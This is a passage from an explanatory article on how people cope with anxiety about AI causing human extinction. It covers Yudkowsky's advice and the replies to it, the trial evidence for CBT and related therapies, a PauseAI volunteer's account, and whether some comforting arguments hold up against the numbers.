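His first method comes from writing fiction. A character who goes mad as the world ends is a cliché, and he refuses to write himself as one. He also tries to remember that the end of the world isn't about him. He has no patience with Robert Oppenheimer for telling President Truman about his remorse over the atomic bomb, because he thinks Oppenheimer was making nuclear weapons a story about his own feelings.

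The third method is to decide to stay sane. Yudkowsky thinks the brain stores some plans in a form that feels like predictions. On rare occasions when he can't get out of bed, he pictures himself getting up in a few moments and lets the picture turn into movement. Similarly, he avoids picturing himself falling apart in response to bad news, because people who expect to fall apart may end up doing so. He doesn't claim this works for everything. He thinks medication is probably faster and more effective than clear thinking if someone's brain is producing too little of a neurotransmitter.

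Raymond Arnold, who had asked him to write the piece, said that this kind of advice had helped him be less melodramatic. Others thought it didn't address their problem. Kaj Sotala replied that the end of the world is so unlike anything people have prepared for that they may not know what a sane response would be. For instance, someone who wanted to leave a mark on the world has to find another purpose if the world is ending. One answer was that staying still and dying quietly is a better plan than going crazy, and people can replace it when they think of something better. That sets a minimum, but it doesn't give Sotala's imagined person a new purpose.

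Another reader said he was anxious without being dramatic about it. He used to read Ord's *The Precipice* before bed and had trouble sleeping, but he didn't see the connection until his girlfriend did. He slept fine once he stopped reading it at night. None of the three methods would have led him to make this change.

Another commenter doubted that people usually go insane when they expect to die. They knew many people who thought AI might kill everyone soon and carried on with their normal lives. If that is typical, Yudkowsky may be crediting his methods for a calm he would have had anyway. His advice could still help people whose friends treat falling apart as the natural response, by making it feel acceptable to stay calm.

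### What therapists suggest, and what researchers have tested

The advice with the best evidence is general advice for anxiety, rather than anything specific to AI. Researchers have tested cognitive behavioural therapy in many randomised trials for anxiety disorders, and it usually does better than a placebo or a waiting list. Trials also support antidepressants and mindfulness courses. Self-compassion exercises, which teach people to treat themselves as kindly as they would a friend, have fewer and mostly smaller trials. There doesn't seem to be a trial of any of these treatments in people who fear extinction from AI, so recommending them assumes that this fear responds to treatment as other fears do.

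That assumption holds less well for some parts of CBT. A therapist can help someone terrified of lifts see that lifts rarely fall, but can't show a client that superintelligence will be safe. The therapist can still work on constant checking, lost sleep and the belief that worrying prevents disaster. A clinical psychology student who commented on Yudkowsky's piece recommended self-compassion because it neither requires people to change their circumstances nor assumes that their worry is out of proportion to the threat.

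The student also advised limiting exposure to upsetting material where possible. This fits Greenberg's view that most alarming articles repeat a danger the reader already knows about, but for AI news it is still only professional opinion. The advice could also be taken too far, since avoiding a feared subject completely can keep the fear going. A reader of the *Precipice* story hoped the lesson wasn't to avoid thinking about anything stressful, and asked whether the book's owner had started reading it in the daytime instead, which he hadn't. For someone who needs to follow AI for work, checking the news once a week at a fixed time would be a reasonable compromise.

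*The Week* passes on a suggestion from *Psychology Today* that therapists help clients separate goals from values. For example, AI might make it impossible to reach the goal of becoming a senior programmer, but someone who values solving problems for other people can still act on that value in many jobs or without one. Acceptance and commitment therapy uses similar exercises and has done reasonably well in trials for anxiety, but those trials test the whole treatment, so they can't show how much these exercises contribute. Separating goals from values also seems better suited to fear of losing a career than to fear of dying.

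Experts quoted in the same article recommend that people do what they can in their own lives or in public life. A volunteer who founded a PauseAI group in Phoenix gives every new member the same advice. After breaking down sobbing in the shower one evening, the volunteer decided to do whatever seemed most useful, despite severe social anxiety, and began by handing out flyers. Almost everyone was nice. The volunteer says a state representative drafted a bill on AI transparency after one meeting with them. They still get depressed when they don't act, and acting still makes them anxious, but the anxiety is now about giving presentations rather than the end of the world. This is one person's story, and someone whose meetings had all gone badly might have felt worse.

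Other people take comfort from arguments, but the numbers don't always support them. One campaigner reminds themselves that everyone is more likely to die of something else in the next several years than from AI. An average 35-year-old American has roughly a 2–3% chance of dying from ordinary causes within ten years, so the claim is false for someone that age who accepts Carla's 6%, though it is true for most people in their seventies.

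Time may also help, and so may talking. One reader of Yudkowsky's April 2022 post said the knowledge that humanity probably wouldn't survive AI felt raw for almost exactly 18 months, and then came to feel like an ordinary fact about the world. Someone who works in psychiatry treated a client for anxiety about the singularity, the point at which AI improves itself beyond human understanding. The psychiatric worker couldn't remove the cause, but he thought talking about it had helped.
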